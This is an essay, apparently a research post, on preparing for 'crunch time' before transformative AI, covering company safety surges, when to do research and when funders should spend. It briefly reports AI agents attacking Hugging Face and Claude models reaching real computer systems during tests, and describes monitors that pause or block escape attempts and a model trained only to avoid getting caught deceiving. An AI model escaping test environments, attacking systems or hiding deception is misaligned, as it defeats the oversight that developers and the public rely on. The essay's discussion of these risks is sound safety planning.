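### Plans for a sudden change in opinion

Some people in AI safety think building a broad coalition will be too slow, because many companies, politicians and activists find the subject inconvenient. They would prepare mainly for a sudden shift in public opinion, most likely after an AI disaster or, failing that, when many people fear for their jobs. Opponents would adapt, so the opportunity might be short, and the plans and the people to carry them out would have to be ready beforehand.

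The summer of 2026 was a mild test of this idea. Amodei published his main proposals for legislation at the end of November, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anyone with a good draft law ready in July would have had a long head start.

Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan if we can't recover from the first one. Frightened politicians may pass bad laws, and fear about jobs could draw attention away from other risks. People can prepare plans without giving up on slower work, and if AI progress levels off, they can go back to building a movement without having lost much.

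### Two real surges

The best available test of what people could do in crunch time is a surge, in which an organisation suddenly puts many people or much of its time into one task. Cotra took part in one after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Hundreds of people had been counting on grants from FTX's charitable foundation, so Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for proposals. Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy for more than six years without making a grant. She then made about 50 in roughly six weeks, or less than five hours each at forty hours a week.

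The surge got researchers their money, but she couldn't examine any one proposal in much depth. Although the grants seemed like reasonable bets to her, nobody had spelled out how a given line of research would lead to a technique that could help prevent an AI takeover.

Cotra's later request for AI agent benchmarks was instead narrow and very detailed, and it led to $25 million in grants. She believes that thorough background research changes decisions in ways that can matter a lot, for example by letting her help researchers find the best version of their idea. She concedes that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much across ten areas with far less effort. Nobody would have time for this much research in a twelve-month window. Cotra could decide quickly in 2022 partly because she had already spent years thinking about AI. A funder could similarly prepare by forming opinions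 now about which research it would pay for.

The second surge was at Anthropic, whose security team decided in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new product features. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other things, the teams cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. Fortune (2026) reports that they also cut off most outbound internet traffic.

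So a large company can redirect many people within a few months, which is mildly encouraging given Cotra's doubts about whether large companies can change anything suddenly. The exit criteria probably helped, because people knew from them what they had to finish.

But Anthropic says its spring surge overlooked security tests run by other organisations, and Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during such tests. US Representative Casar's office pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking through its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office added that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

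While 150 extra engineers were improving security, a serious failure was happening somewhere they weren't looking. More people wouldn't necessarily have found it, but a drill might have exposed it if the outside testers had taken part and somebody had asked what would happen if a test environment was accidentally connected to the internet.

Both companies have since automated part of their response, which saves people from deciding in a hurry. Fortune reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and to pause the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's version blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment and then alerts a human.

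Anthropic began another surge in November 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* notes that the company had gone public only two weeks earlier, so it was willing to do this despite having new shareholders.

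This is closer to what the companies' plans for crunch time require, because it takes people away from making AI more capable, whereas in the first surge Anthropic mostly gave up new product features. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* may make later surges easier. It publishes goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy in advance, partly because many of them require departments to work together.

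### Which preparations need a window

Forethought argues that little would be lost by doing much of this preparation even if an intelligence explosion never comes, and compares it to buying home insurance before there is smoke. This argument holds better for some preparations than for others.

| Preparation | Value if no window ever opens | Value if one does |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles and vaccine production | Protects people in ordinary pandemics | Covers the time before AI can run factories |
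| Letting officials use AI | Better and faster government work | Helps regulators keep up with companies |
| Better computer security | Fewer thefts and break-ins | Makes it harder to steal a model, and harder for a model to escape |
| Learning fields, finding the best rhythm of rest, adopting new tools | A more productive career | Saves time that people can't spare |
| Familiarity with a treaty to slow AI | Some, if governments want to slow AI for other reasons | Could save years of persuasion |
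| Drills for the start of crunch time | Perhaps better teamwork | Saves weeks of argument |
| A promise to share power after superintelligence | Almost none | Could prevent a race or a war |

People who doubt that there will be a window can still support everything in the first four rows. The last three are harder to justify, and the case for them depends on how likely the window is and how many resources the preparation requires.

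Suppose a team spends one week a year on drills for five years, and this would save it six weeks at the start of the window. If a week in the window is worth the same as any other, the drills are worthwhile only if the chance of a window is above 83%. If it is worth three ordinary weeks, the threshold falls to 28%. One-day annual drills would take five working days in total. Even if they saved only three weeks, the threshold would be 33%, or 11% if window weeks are worth three times as much. A team that isn't sure about crunch time could start with a one-day drill.

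## Whether the window makes earlier research worth more or less

A researcher who expects the last months to matter most might wonder whether work done years earlier is worthwhile. Toby Ord answered a more general version of this question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He thought people should leave most direct research until later and begin with work that would improve it.

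### Ord's advice

Ord thinks we are nearsighted about time. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then learn that a different part of AI was more dangerous, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Her choice was reasonable, but she would have achieved more by doing the work once she knew more. An hour of direct research today is therefore worth less the further away the danger is.

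He also gives several reasons to work early. It is better to find out soon if a field is heading in the wrong direction, so an hour spent showing that a popular method fails is worth more before people have spent years on it. An hour spent learning benefits a researcher for the rest of their career. An hour spent bringing in new people may do even more good, since some of them will recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may collapse or lose its values.

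His last reason is serial depth, meaning that some work has to be done in stages, one after another. Builders can't start on the tenth floor before they finish the ninth. An hour spent on an early stage may be worth a lot because extra workers at the end can't replace it. Ord was least certain about this reason, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or on the field's direction might have ten times as much. He still thought some early research was worth doing for its effect on later work, for example to find out whether the risk was real or to make the subject academically respectable.

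These guesses assumed there was plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. If a movement grows by 20% a year, an hour of labour becomes about 95 hours in 25 years, but only 1.7 in three years. Ord also recommended this emphasis for "the next decade", which ended in 2024, so his advice is partly out of date as a reason to put off research in 2026.

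In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied that Ord's picture changes if nobody knows when AI will arrive. If it comes early, only people working now can help, so an extra hour of their work is a larger share of the total and probably does more good than if AI comes late, after many others have worked on the problem.

Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at AI arriving in the following fifty, using the median guesses of colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They estimated that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that work on the early case would be 1.5 times as well aimed, and that the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable,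 even though almost everyone considered that case less likely.

In a second model, research attracts more research, which favours the late case and makes work on it about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay in between, and the individual guesses varied enough to reverse the result. His early period runs until 2035, and many forecasters now expect transformative AI before then. If the two cases were equally likely and nothing else changed, early-case work would be 15 times as valuable as late-case work in the first model and three times as valuable in the second. The other guesses are out of date too, so these figures show only how much the balance depends on when transformative AI is expected.

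Ord's emphasis has shifted. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he says that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work now more valuable. He still thinks people in the field underrate projects that take five years or more to produce results.

### The case for leaving it until later

The window is another reason to wait, because later researchers will be able to study the dangerous systems themselves and will have AI to help them. Some work can't start earlier, since nobody can check the code of a system that doesn't exist yet or test how that system behaves under pressure. "Endgame safety" is a name for the work that people can't do, or haven't done, before the window.

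If late researchers will be much better placed, early direct work may save them very little time. Suppose AI does a certain kind of research a hundred times as fast as people do. A month of human work now would then save about seven hours in the window, or none if the results are about the wrong systems.

The weakness of this argument is that researchers can't save their hours for later the way funders can save money. The alternative to early research is therefore another use of the same time, such as learning a field or training other people. If a researcher has no better use for the time, even research that saves seven hours is worth doing.

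### What a rush can't supply

Late researchers will also be worse off than today's in some ways. They will be short of time because somebody less careful may deploy a similar system first if they delay. Hiring ten times as many people won't make the work go ten times as fast, because the later recruits will probably know less than the people already in the field, and somebody will have to stop work to train them.

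Researchers who find a problem during the window also may not know how to solve it. They might catch a model deceiving them and train it until the deception seems to stop, when they have only taught it not to get caught. Or they might discover that the whole design is unsafe, and by then any competing approach would be too far behind to develop in time. The same discovery several years earlier might have persuaded developers to choose a different design.

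Theory may suffer most from a lack of time. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that solving a deep theoretical problem often takes several insights, each hard to reach without the one before. If a hundred AI systems work on the problem in parallel, they all look for the first insight, and when one of them finds it, they all start looking for the second.

Suppose a theory needs five insights in sequence, and each takes at least four months however many AI workers there are. The whole sequence takes at least twenty months, so a team that starts from nothing in a twelve-month window can reach only three of them. If people had spent eight months finding the first two beforehand, the team could finish just in time.

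People disagree about the four-month minimum. If insights came at random to researchers who thought independently, a hundred of them would need, on average, only a hundredth of the time that one would. But copies of the same AI don't think independently. Trammell (2026) suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects developers to eventually make teams of AI systems more varied. Faster chips could also shorten each step, which adding workers may not do.

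However, Trammell's main argument is about AI research in general. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results, and many experiments include steps that have to happen in order. If these limits slow capability research as much as safety research, superintelligence will take longer to arrive and the theorists will have more time. Early theory is worth the most if safety research depends on long sequences of ideas and capability research doesn't.

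According to Wiblin's summary of a later interview with Ord, AI's prospects for improving itself largely depend on whether progress comes mostly from hill climbing (many small improvements, each building on the last) or from rare creative ideas. Current models may be able to manage hill climbing, but they haven't yet shown that they can produce such ideas. If hill climbing is enough to make AI more powerful but not to make it safe, the window could pass without producing the ideas that safety requires.

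Ord's doubt about serial depth also bears on when to start. If a head start of a couple of years is enough, there was reason to wait in 2014, but anyone who thinks the window could open in 2028 has reason to start now.

Early research also trains people who will be needed later, even when its results turn out to be useless. Someone who spent two years on a method that didn't work should be quicker to notice when an AI proposes a version of it. One commenter on the 2025 forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* said they got value from language models only on questions whose answers they almost knew, because they could then recognize a wrong answer and quickly check a right one. Another asked whether current safety research was more about training researchers than about the knowledge it produced. The post's author hadn't meant that, but accepted it as a valid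 reading and thought both were significant.

### Adding or multiplying

The post compares two models of how early human research might combine with late AI research. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain total amount of research, whether humans or AI do it. In the multiplicative model, humans increasingly direct and judge the AI's work, so the more they understand, the more useful research they get out of it.

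Suppose late AI labour is worth 1,000 units. Ten more units of early work would raise the total by about 1% if they only added to it, but would add 100 units if they made the late labour 10% more useful. Early work can be worthwhile with a much smaller effect than that, because a 1% improvement in late labour adds ten units, as much as the early work would add directly.

The gap between the models grows with the amount of AI labour that people expect:

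| Late AI labour | Gain from ten early units if they only add | Gain if they make late labour 10% more useful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

So believing that AI will do nearly all the work doesn't settle whether early work matters. In the bottom row, early research is either negligible or the most valuable work anyone could do. Early research can also multiply the value of late labour downwards. In the middle row, a mistaken theory that makes late labour 10% less useful removes 100 units, and researchers who are confident in the theory may not notice.

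Readers of the post also disagreed about which early work would have a multiplier effect. One expected research on scalable oversight (methods for checking AI systems that are too capable or too numerous for people to check unaided) to help more than becoming an expert on a particular problem in order to supervise AI working on it. This reader thought that expert supervisors wouldn't be the bottleneck for long, and that better oversight would help with everyone's problems and let people use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe.

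The reply was that nobody can measure that risk, since experts' estimates of doom range from 0.0001% to 99%, and that measuring it properly would take the kind of fundamental progress direct research is meant to produce. The first reader thought a safety team would only need to be equally worried about two plans. That seems workable for choosing between similar plans, but it relies on the team knowing what to worry about, and early research is one way to learn that.

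An experiment could help distinguish the additive and multiplicative models by varying how much the human supervisors know and how much AI labour they have. Suppose experts with 100 units of AI labour score ten points higher than newcomers with the same amount. If the models are right about expertise, the gap with 1,000 units should still be about ten points under the additive model, but about a hundred under the multiplicative one. If the gap shrinks, AI is replacing the experts' knowledge. The graders shouldn't know which team produced which result.

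In the two experiments on AI researchers from the summer of 2026, AI did well when people chose the problems and the tests, and badly when it had to decide what was worth trying. This would be expected if human judgement multiplies the value of AI labour, but it could also just mean that the models weren't good enough yet.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some point, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. If groups with better-informed human supervisors reached that point later, that would support the multiplicative model. Researchers could also withhold older safety papers from some agents to see how much worse they did, although the agents may have already learned the papers' contents in training.

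### Four kinds of early work

For theory, the window raises the value of early work if ideas have to come in sequence and AI can't make each step much shorter. It lowers that value if AI becomes good at theory first. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI will be very good at mathematical research. In that case, people could leave many proofs until later and spend their time now working out which statements are worth proving. One reader of the 2025 post similarly recommended working on problems that are hard for AI to speed up now but could become easy to speed up after a few years of hard work, and gave the theoretical research of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as an example.

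Experiments on current models are more exposed to the nearsightedness Ord describes, because their value depends on how much the dangerous systems will resemble today's, and therefore on when the window opens. Many results may carry over if it opens in 2028, but probably fewer will if it opens in 2035, since Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote *Broad Timelines*. Many of these experiments also have clear measures of success, so AI could easily repeat them on the newer models. Expecting a window therefore lowers the value of most individual findings, but raises the value of methods for monitoring and controlling AI, because people need those before they can safely rely on its help.

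Field building depends on new people having time to become useful, and on people still being useful by then. Ord considered writing another book, which he thought would take about five years to have a real impact. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book kept 80% of its expected value. It would only have to be 1.25 times as good as something quicker to be the better choice. If the chance were 60%, it would have to be 2.5 times as good.

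Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines. He made that guess before the forecasts of November 2026, and people who accept those forecasts should probably lower it. A shorter programme may still be worth running for people who already have most of the skills. In the multiplicative model, it could be very valuable, because each person who can judge AI research makes a lot of AI labour more useful.

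For governance, the important premise is that institutions won't speed up as much as research does. If that's true, believing in a window makes it more valuable to start early. Consensus takes time even when the arguments are sound, because somebody has to find clear ways to explain them and gather evidence, and stubborn opponents may never change their minds. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, some solutions, such as reforming slow institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion.

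But a late window lowers the value of proposals designed around today's companies and politicians, who may no longer be in charge by then. Ord also expects public opinion to be very different by 2035, perhaps after large job losses, so a law that has no chance today might pass easily. Work on general ideas, or on governments' ability to understand AI, should hold its value better than work on rules that name a particular technique.

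### Waiting and sprinting

The belief that late work counts most can easily become an excuse to delay work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that people who call present work marginal may be short of ideas, though it also describes their reasoning as having a certain logic. People can use the same excuse every year, because next year's researchers will always know more than this year's.

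Someone with a good reason to wait should be able to say what they are waiting for and what they are doing in the meantime. A researcher who can't choose a method until developers settle on a design could work out what to do for each likely design. That is more useful than just waiting, and it may show that some of the work is the same for all of them.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord warns officials against a similar mistake. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't erupt because the experts also find that credible. Nobody is likely to know when transformative AI will arrive until it is nearly here, so officials who wait for certainty will be left with only blunt, hurried measures.

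The opposite mistake is to act as if crunch time had already started and would never end. Anyone who started sprinting in response to Yudkowsky's 2010 announcement would have been sprinting for sixteen years. Ord says we are in a race against AI timelines but don't know whether it is a sprint or a marathon.

Suppose a researcher produces 30% more than usual for a year by giving up rest and friends, but then burns out and produces only 60% of the usual amount. After twelve months they are 3.6 months of normal work ahead of a colleague who kept to a normal pace. They then lose 0.4 months of that lead every month, so the colleague catches up by month 21. The sprint pays off only if the work stops mattering before then, and a researcher who starts too early may be exhausted when the window opens.

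Long hours aren't the only cause of exhaustion. Cotra took four months off in late 2024, after eight years of working very hard. When Wiblin asked why she had felt burnt out, she talked mostly about losing a manager who used to argue with her about the substance of her work, and about feeling alone in her job. A team that wants its people to last until the window opens should give them enough time off and make sure they have someone to argue with about their work.

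## Whether to save money for the window

Funders can save their money for the window, unlike researchers, who can't save their time, and the money may grow while they wait. A dollar invested now and spent on AI labour in the window could do far more good than a dollar spent this year. It could also arrive too late, or at the same time as everyone else's. A few people modelled this choice before 2026, when new AI fortunes made it much more urgent.

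### What the models recommend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder buys some research and some influence and invests the rest. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe models. Influence means control over how companies develop AI, through personal contacts or laws. Part of what the funder buys each year is still useful later. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date. Influence loses half its value in under three years, for example because new companies overtake the ones the funder knows.

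Spending has strongly diminishing returns. The research gained in a year is proportional to that year's spending to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget buys only 23% more. The power for influence is 0.2, so doubling the budget buys 15% more. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it, and eventually costs fifty times as much as in 2015.

These returns make a last-minute rush very inefficient. Suppose one unit of money spent in a year buys one unit of research. A funder who spends one unit a year for ten years gets ten units of research, while one who saves all ten to spend in the final year gets 10^0.3, or about two.

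The chance that AGI goes well depends on both stocks. As they grow, it rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. For each year, the model multiplies this chance by the probability that AGI arrives that year, with a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes, and then adds up the results. The best spending plan has the highest total. The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

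| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3% of its money a year. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan scored 12% to 39% higher if the median arrival date was 2030, but only 2% to 12% higher if it was 2050. The problem's difficulty has opposite effects for the earliest and latest median dates, probably because a funder with a hard problem and plenty of time can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, whereas a funder with little time has to try at once.

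The basic results assume no warning. In other runs, a fire alarm goes off and the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. The funder would then want to spend everything it has left, but may struggle to sell investments or move money that fast, or may suspect a false alarm. Cook and Corlouer therefore let it spend only 10% of its capital over six months, or 20% over a year. The six-month alarm raised the score by 36% and the one-year alarm by 56%.

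In these runs, a funder who would get a warning spent more beforehand rather than saving more for it. This is probably because Cook and Corlouer set the returns to last-minute research money very low. Doubling that money buys only 3.5% more research, while doubling the research already done makes the last-minute work 23% more productive. In a later set of runs with the same returns before and after the alarm, Cook expected the alarm to lower early spending. So an alarm is a reason to save only if money is still useful after it, and AI labour is the main reason to think it might be.

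The later runs also drew most of the other inputs at random from a range of plausible values. The best simple plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% a year afterwards. Cook warned that there were only a few runs. He had also thought about each of the original inputs for "at least five minutes", and about some of them for only that long.

Those inputs are now out of date. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2040 for AGI, and even the shortest case in the table gave only a 25% chance by 2027. Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 have shorter timelines than the model's most urgent case. The estimate of available money became outdated even sooner. More than half of the starting wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed within weeks. There is probably much more money now, which is also a reason to spend faster. In the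 model, multiplying the starting capital by ten led to a much higher spending rate.

Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to the idea of crunch time, and they use the phrase. The funder has a stock of resources that grow, such as people, skills, trust and money, and can turn them into direct work that loses about 40% of its value each year. It should convert no more than about 3% of the stock a year at first if the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if the median is 2030. But a funder that converts little may be spending heavily on training people rather than saving cash.

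Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model with six inputs: the starting capital, the rate of return, and a median and a spread for both the arrival date of AGI and the cost of making it safe. Donors decide once a decade how much to spend. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before they have paid for enough research. Otherwise everyone survives, and the donors can spend what is left on other good things.

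The recommended spending rates are much lower than Cook and Corlouer's. They peak at 3% a year if the median AGI arrival date is around 2050, and at 5% if it is only a decade away. If the median is a hundred years away, donors should spend nothing for the first fifty. The rates are low partly because donors in the model value the money they have left after AGI. In an earlier draft of the model, that money had no value, and donors spent a much larger share each decade and sometimes everything at once. Cook and Corlouer's funder also has no use for leftover money. The two models therefore differ partly in whether they assume money will still matter after AGI, which became one of the main disagreements in 2026.

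### The case for waiting, and the reply

Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* is a conversation between Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson about early-stage research. They argue that philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously should expect very high returns, plausibly ten to a hundred times their money, because the market doesn't seem to have priced it in. They also argue that donors shouldn't treat AGI as a hard deadline, and that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion rather than before it.

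Part of their argument is that organisations struggle to grow today because they can't find enough good people, and that AI that fully substitutes for people would remove that limit. Prices would also change once thinking became cheap. For a while, philanthropists who adapted faster than large institutions might find what the episode's summary calls "crazy philanthropic bargains".

Carol N (2026) replied to MacAskill in August for the funding platform Manifund, in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. She reports that MacAskill's draft had a large donor giving perhaps 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, whereas Manifund thinks the figure should be more like 30% to 50%. Spread evenly, these come to about 1.5% a year for MacAskill and 9% to 15% for Manifund. MacAskill's annual rate is below every rate in Cook and Corlouer's table, while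 Manifund's is close to their rates for a problem of medium difficulty and a median of 2040 or 2050.

Her first argument is that total giving will grow faster than investments in AI. She imagines a donor whose $1 billion would be half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits, the money grows to $10 billion. But other donors with about $100 billion a year to give are also waiting, and their money is in AI stocks too, so it grows to $1 trillion a year. The donor's share falls from 50% to 1%.

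The tenfold return makes no difference to this result. If nobody's investments grew, the donor would have $1 billion in a pool of $100 billion, which is also 1%. The donor's share shrinks only because new donors add money, so waiting would preserve it only if the donor's investments did about a hundred times as well as everyone else's.

But a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean a smaller impact. Carol N assumes impact is proportional to share and calls this a simple model. If money buys AI labour and each extra hour is as useful as the last, the donor with $10 billion gets ten times as much done, however much everyone else gives. The table compares the two choices under several assumptions.

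| How results depend on giving | Better choice | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Impact is proportional to the donor's share | Give now | 50 times |
| Every doubling of total giving helps equally | Give now | About 70 times |
| Every doubling of total giving produces 57% more | Neither | Equal |
| Results are proportional to the labour bought, at today's price | Wait | 10 times |
| The same, but labour costs a tenth as much | Wait | 100 times |

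The second row seems to describe today's AI safety charities fairly well. By one estimate, an extra dollar becomes about half as valuable each time yearly spending doubles, as it would if every doubling helped equally. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI labour to behave more like the bottom rows. It would have to come quite close to them, because waiting is better only if doubling the total achieves over 57% more. Even then, extra money stops helping once other donors have paid for all the useful work, so another $10 billion adds nothing if the trillion dollars a year is enough for that.

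Cook and Corlouer's returns lead to a similar conclusion. If the funder who saved ten units of money earned a hundredfold return on them, it would have 1,000 units to spend in the last year. At a power of 0.3, these would buy about eight units of research, still fewer than the ten that steady spending buys. Without diminishing returns, they would buy 1,000. So whether a hundredfold return is worth waiting for depends mostly on how much useful work the money can buy at the end.

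The new donors may also give much less than the example assumes. According to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, wealthy people tend to give only 1% or 1.5% a year, compared with estimates in the range of 10% of philanthropic capital. If the trillion dollars a year is 10% of the new donors' capital, giving 1.5% would come to $150 billion, and the patient donor's share would be about 6%. Asterisk also points out that wealth advisers are marketing donor-advised funds to newly rich Anthropic employees. These accounts give the donor the full tax benefit at once, but the money typically sits idle for a long time. *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* notes that the OpenAI Foundation is worth over $100 billion and has promised to spend less than 1% of that in 2026, mostly on other causes.

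When other donors give slowly, waiting looks better for a single donor, but their example also shows how easily waiting becomes permanent. MacAskill and Davidson discuss the risk that donors' values drift over a long period of saving. One remedy is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution says what the money is for. Whoever writes the constitution would have to anticipate a period that nobody understands well yet, or leave a lot to the trustees' judgement.

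Readers of the reply at Manifund argued about the returns. One thought it strange to treat high returns as known in advance, since more people would buy the stocks if the gains were that obvious. The same reader held as much AI stock as possible, but thought donors should compare a particular investment with a particular grant instead of assuming that one of them is better.

### Whether late money would still matter

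Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #181*, calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". He thinks that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to make it go well. He argues that by the time the saved money is ready, either everyone will be dead or humanity will have lost, or things will be going well, in which case funding will be abundant and the best opportunities will have passed. He also objects that investing in AI, if anything, speeds it up. He does accept hedging against different possible futures.

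Mowshowitz's alternatives leave out the period when MacAskill wants to spend, in which AI can do most of the work and people can still affect the outcome. If people lose that influence before AI labour is good enough to buy, Mowshowitz is right and the savings are useless. But a window of eighteen months would give a prepared funder time to spend a lot.

Carol N has a related worry about control. MacAskill suggested that a donor could even have "some aligned AI" run a foundation. To her, waiting until AI is much better and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. She would rather use AI for good while people still have some control over it. This is a strong objection to saving until late in the explosion, but it is weaker if the money is spent in the first months, when humans could still choose the projects.

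In a later comment, she traced part of the disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks the possible futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so aiming for the best ones is more valuable than preventing extinction. Donors who agree have less reason to fear giving too late to reduce takeover risk, and they may see more clearly how to influence the future once the explosion has begun. Mowshowitz worries mostly about whether anyone will be alive. The two could therefore give at very different times even if they agreed about investment returns and the price of AI labour.

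### Money that has to come early

MacAskill doesn't want donors to stop giving. He distinguishes ordinary grants, investments, and grants that will let a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks the last kind will often look best. Carol N mostly agrees, but thinks such grants overlap heavily with ordinary ones, because a grant now helps create an organisation that can use a larger one later. If so, their disagreement is smaller than the gap between 5% and 50% suggests.

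New organisations have to work out what to do and then earn the trust of officials, journalists or laboratories. A policy group that opens in the middle of the window will have no track record when it asks for a meeting. Large new funders will also have to choose at first among existing organisations, so a small grant in 2026 can determine what a much larger one pays for in 2028. Applicants often wait three to six months for a decision, which is another reason to apply well before the window opens.

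Funders need practice too. Carol N doubts that anyone can go quickly from giving away small amounts to giving away huge ones and do it well. MacAskill similarly worries that his own argument may fail if philanthropy can grow only through a series of real-world lessons that more AI labour can't speed up.

Suppose a funder wants to give $10 billion in 2030 and can at most triple its giving each year without giving badly. It has to give about $3.3 billion in 2029, $1.1 billion in 2028, $370 million in 2027 and $120 million in 2026. A third of its total giving therefore comes before 2030, even though it is aiming to spend in 2030. If it can only double its giving each year, almost half comes before 2030. These shares happen to match Manifund's 30% to 50%. If AI lets the funder increase its giving tenfold each year, the early share falls to 10%, much closer to MacAskill's figure. If the funder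 invests its money until it gives it away, early giving takes a larger share of today's budget in each case, because the money for 2030 has longer to grow.

Some chances to give disappear if donors wait. Carol N expects $20 billion of spending on the 2026 US election and probably a lot more on the 2028 one. She thinks having wise leaders in charge of the American government during the intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. Direct contributions to a political campaign are capped at about $7,000 per donor, so a donor who skips one election can't give double at the next. A reader of her post wanted early money for disaster resilience work, such as pilot factories and trials of growing crops under nuclear winter conditions.

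MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. This makes sense, because someone with $10,000 can fund one of today's best opportunities without exhausting it, while someone with $10 billion can't. They also mention the danger that large donors who overspend now will attract grifters or distort the field.

Much of the new money can't arrive early in any case. Anthropic's staff and founders can't sell their shares at will, and probably won't be able to until about six months after its public offering. They are therefore unlikely to donate much before 2027, when the window could already open according to the shortest forecasts. To give sooner, they could borrow against their future giving or arrange a swap, in which a donor to another cause gives to AI safety now and they support that cause later.

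### Buying AI labour

Estimates of the money available for AI safety philanthropy range from about $40 billion to nearly $100 billion, most of it from Anthropic. The field's charities spend about $1 billion a year, so donors could fund them at this rate for many years and still have most of the money left. Buying AI labour during the intelligence explosion is one of the few ideas that might use up the rest, but nobody has shown that donors could spend even $10 billion well this way.

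An AI agent cost $4 an hour in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. At that rate, $10 billion would keep about 285,000 agents running continuously for a year, nearly three times the AI workforce Cotra imagined for a whole company. It would be much harder to find good problems for that many agents and people who could check their results. If checking is the bottleneck, money spent beforehand on training experts and on better ways to check AI's work could be worth more than money saved for more agents.

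Speaking to 80,000 Hours from a grantmaker's point of view, Cotra said she expects funders to move from paying salaries to paying for computing power. But the best models might not be for sale. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion may want all its computing power for itself, or may think its newest system too dangerous to sell. A funder could then have billions of dollars but access only to older models. These might still be good at well-specified safety work, but they would be a generation behind the systems the funder was worried about. The funder might do better to negotiate access years ahead, while companies still want its goodwill.

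A funder could hedge against a rise in the price of computing by holding AI stocks or chips. Suppose it sets aside $1 billion in cash and the price triples when the window opens. The cash then buys a third as much computing. Stocks that also tripled would buy as much as before, and stocks that doubled would buy two-thirds as much. Stocks should also do best if AI progresses quickly, which is when the funder would need the money. But they are no use if nobody will sell computing at any price. Owning chips protects against that, although chips age quickly and somebody has to house, power and run them. The funder would also need a model to run on them, either a leading one licensed from a laboratory or a good one that anyone can download.

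The money would also have to go through approval processes that funders built for much smaller grants. Spending $10 billion would take 400 programmes the size of Cotra's $25 million one for AI agent benchmarks. A board that needs three months to approve a large grant would use up a quarter of a twelve-month window. A funder could prepare for this now by deciding which staff can commit money and how much, and testing the process on a small purchase of AI labour.

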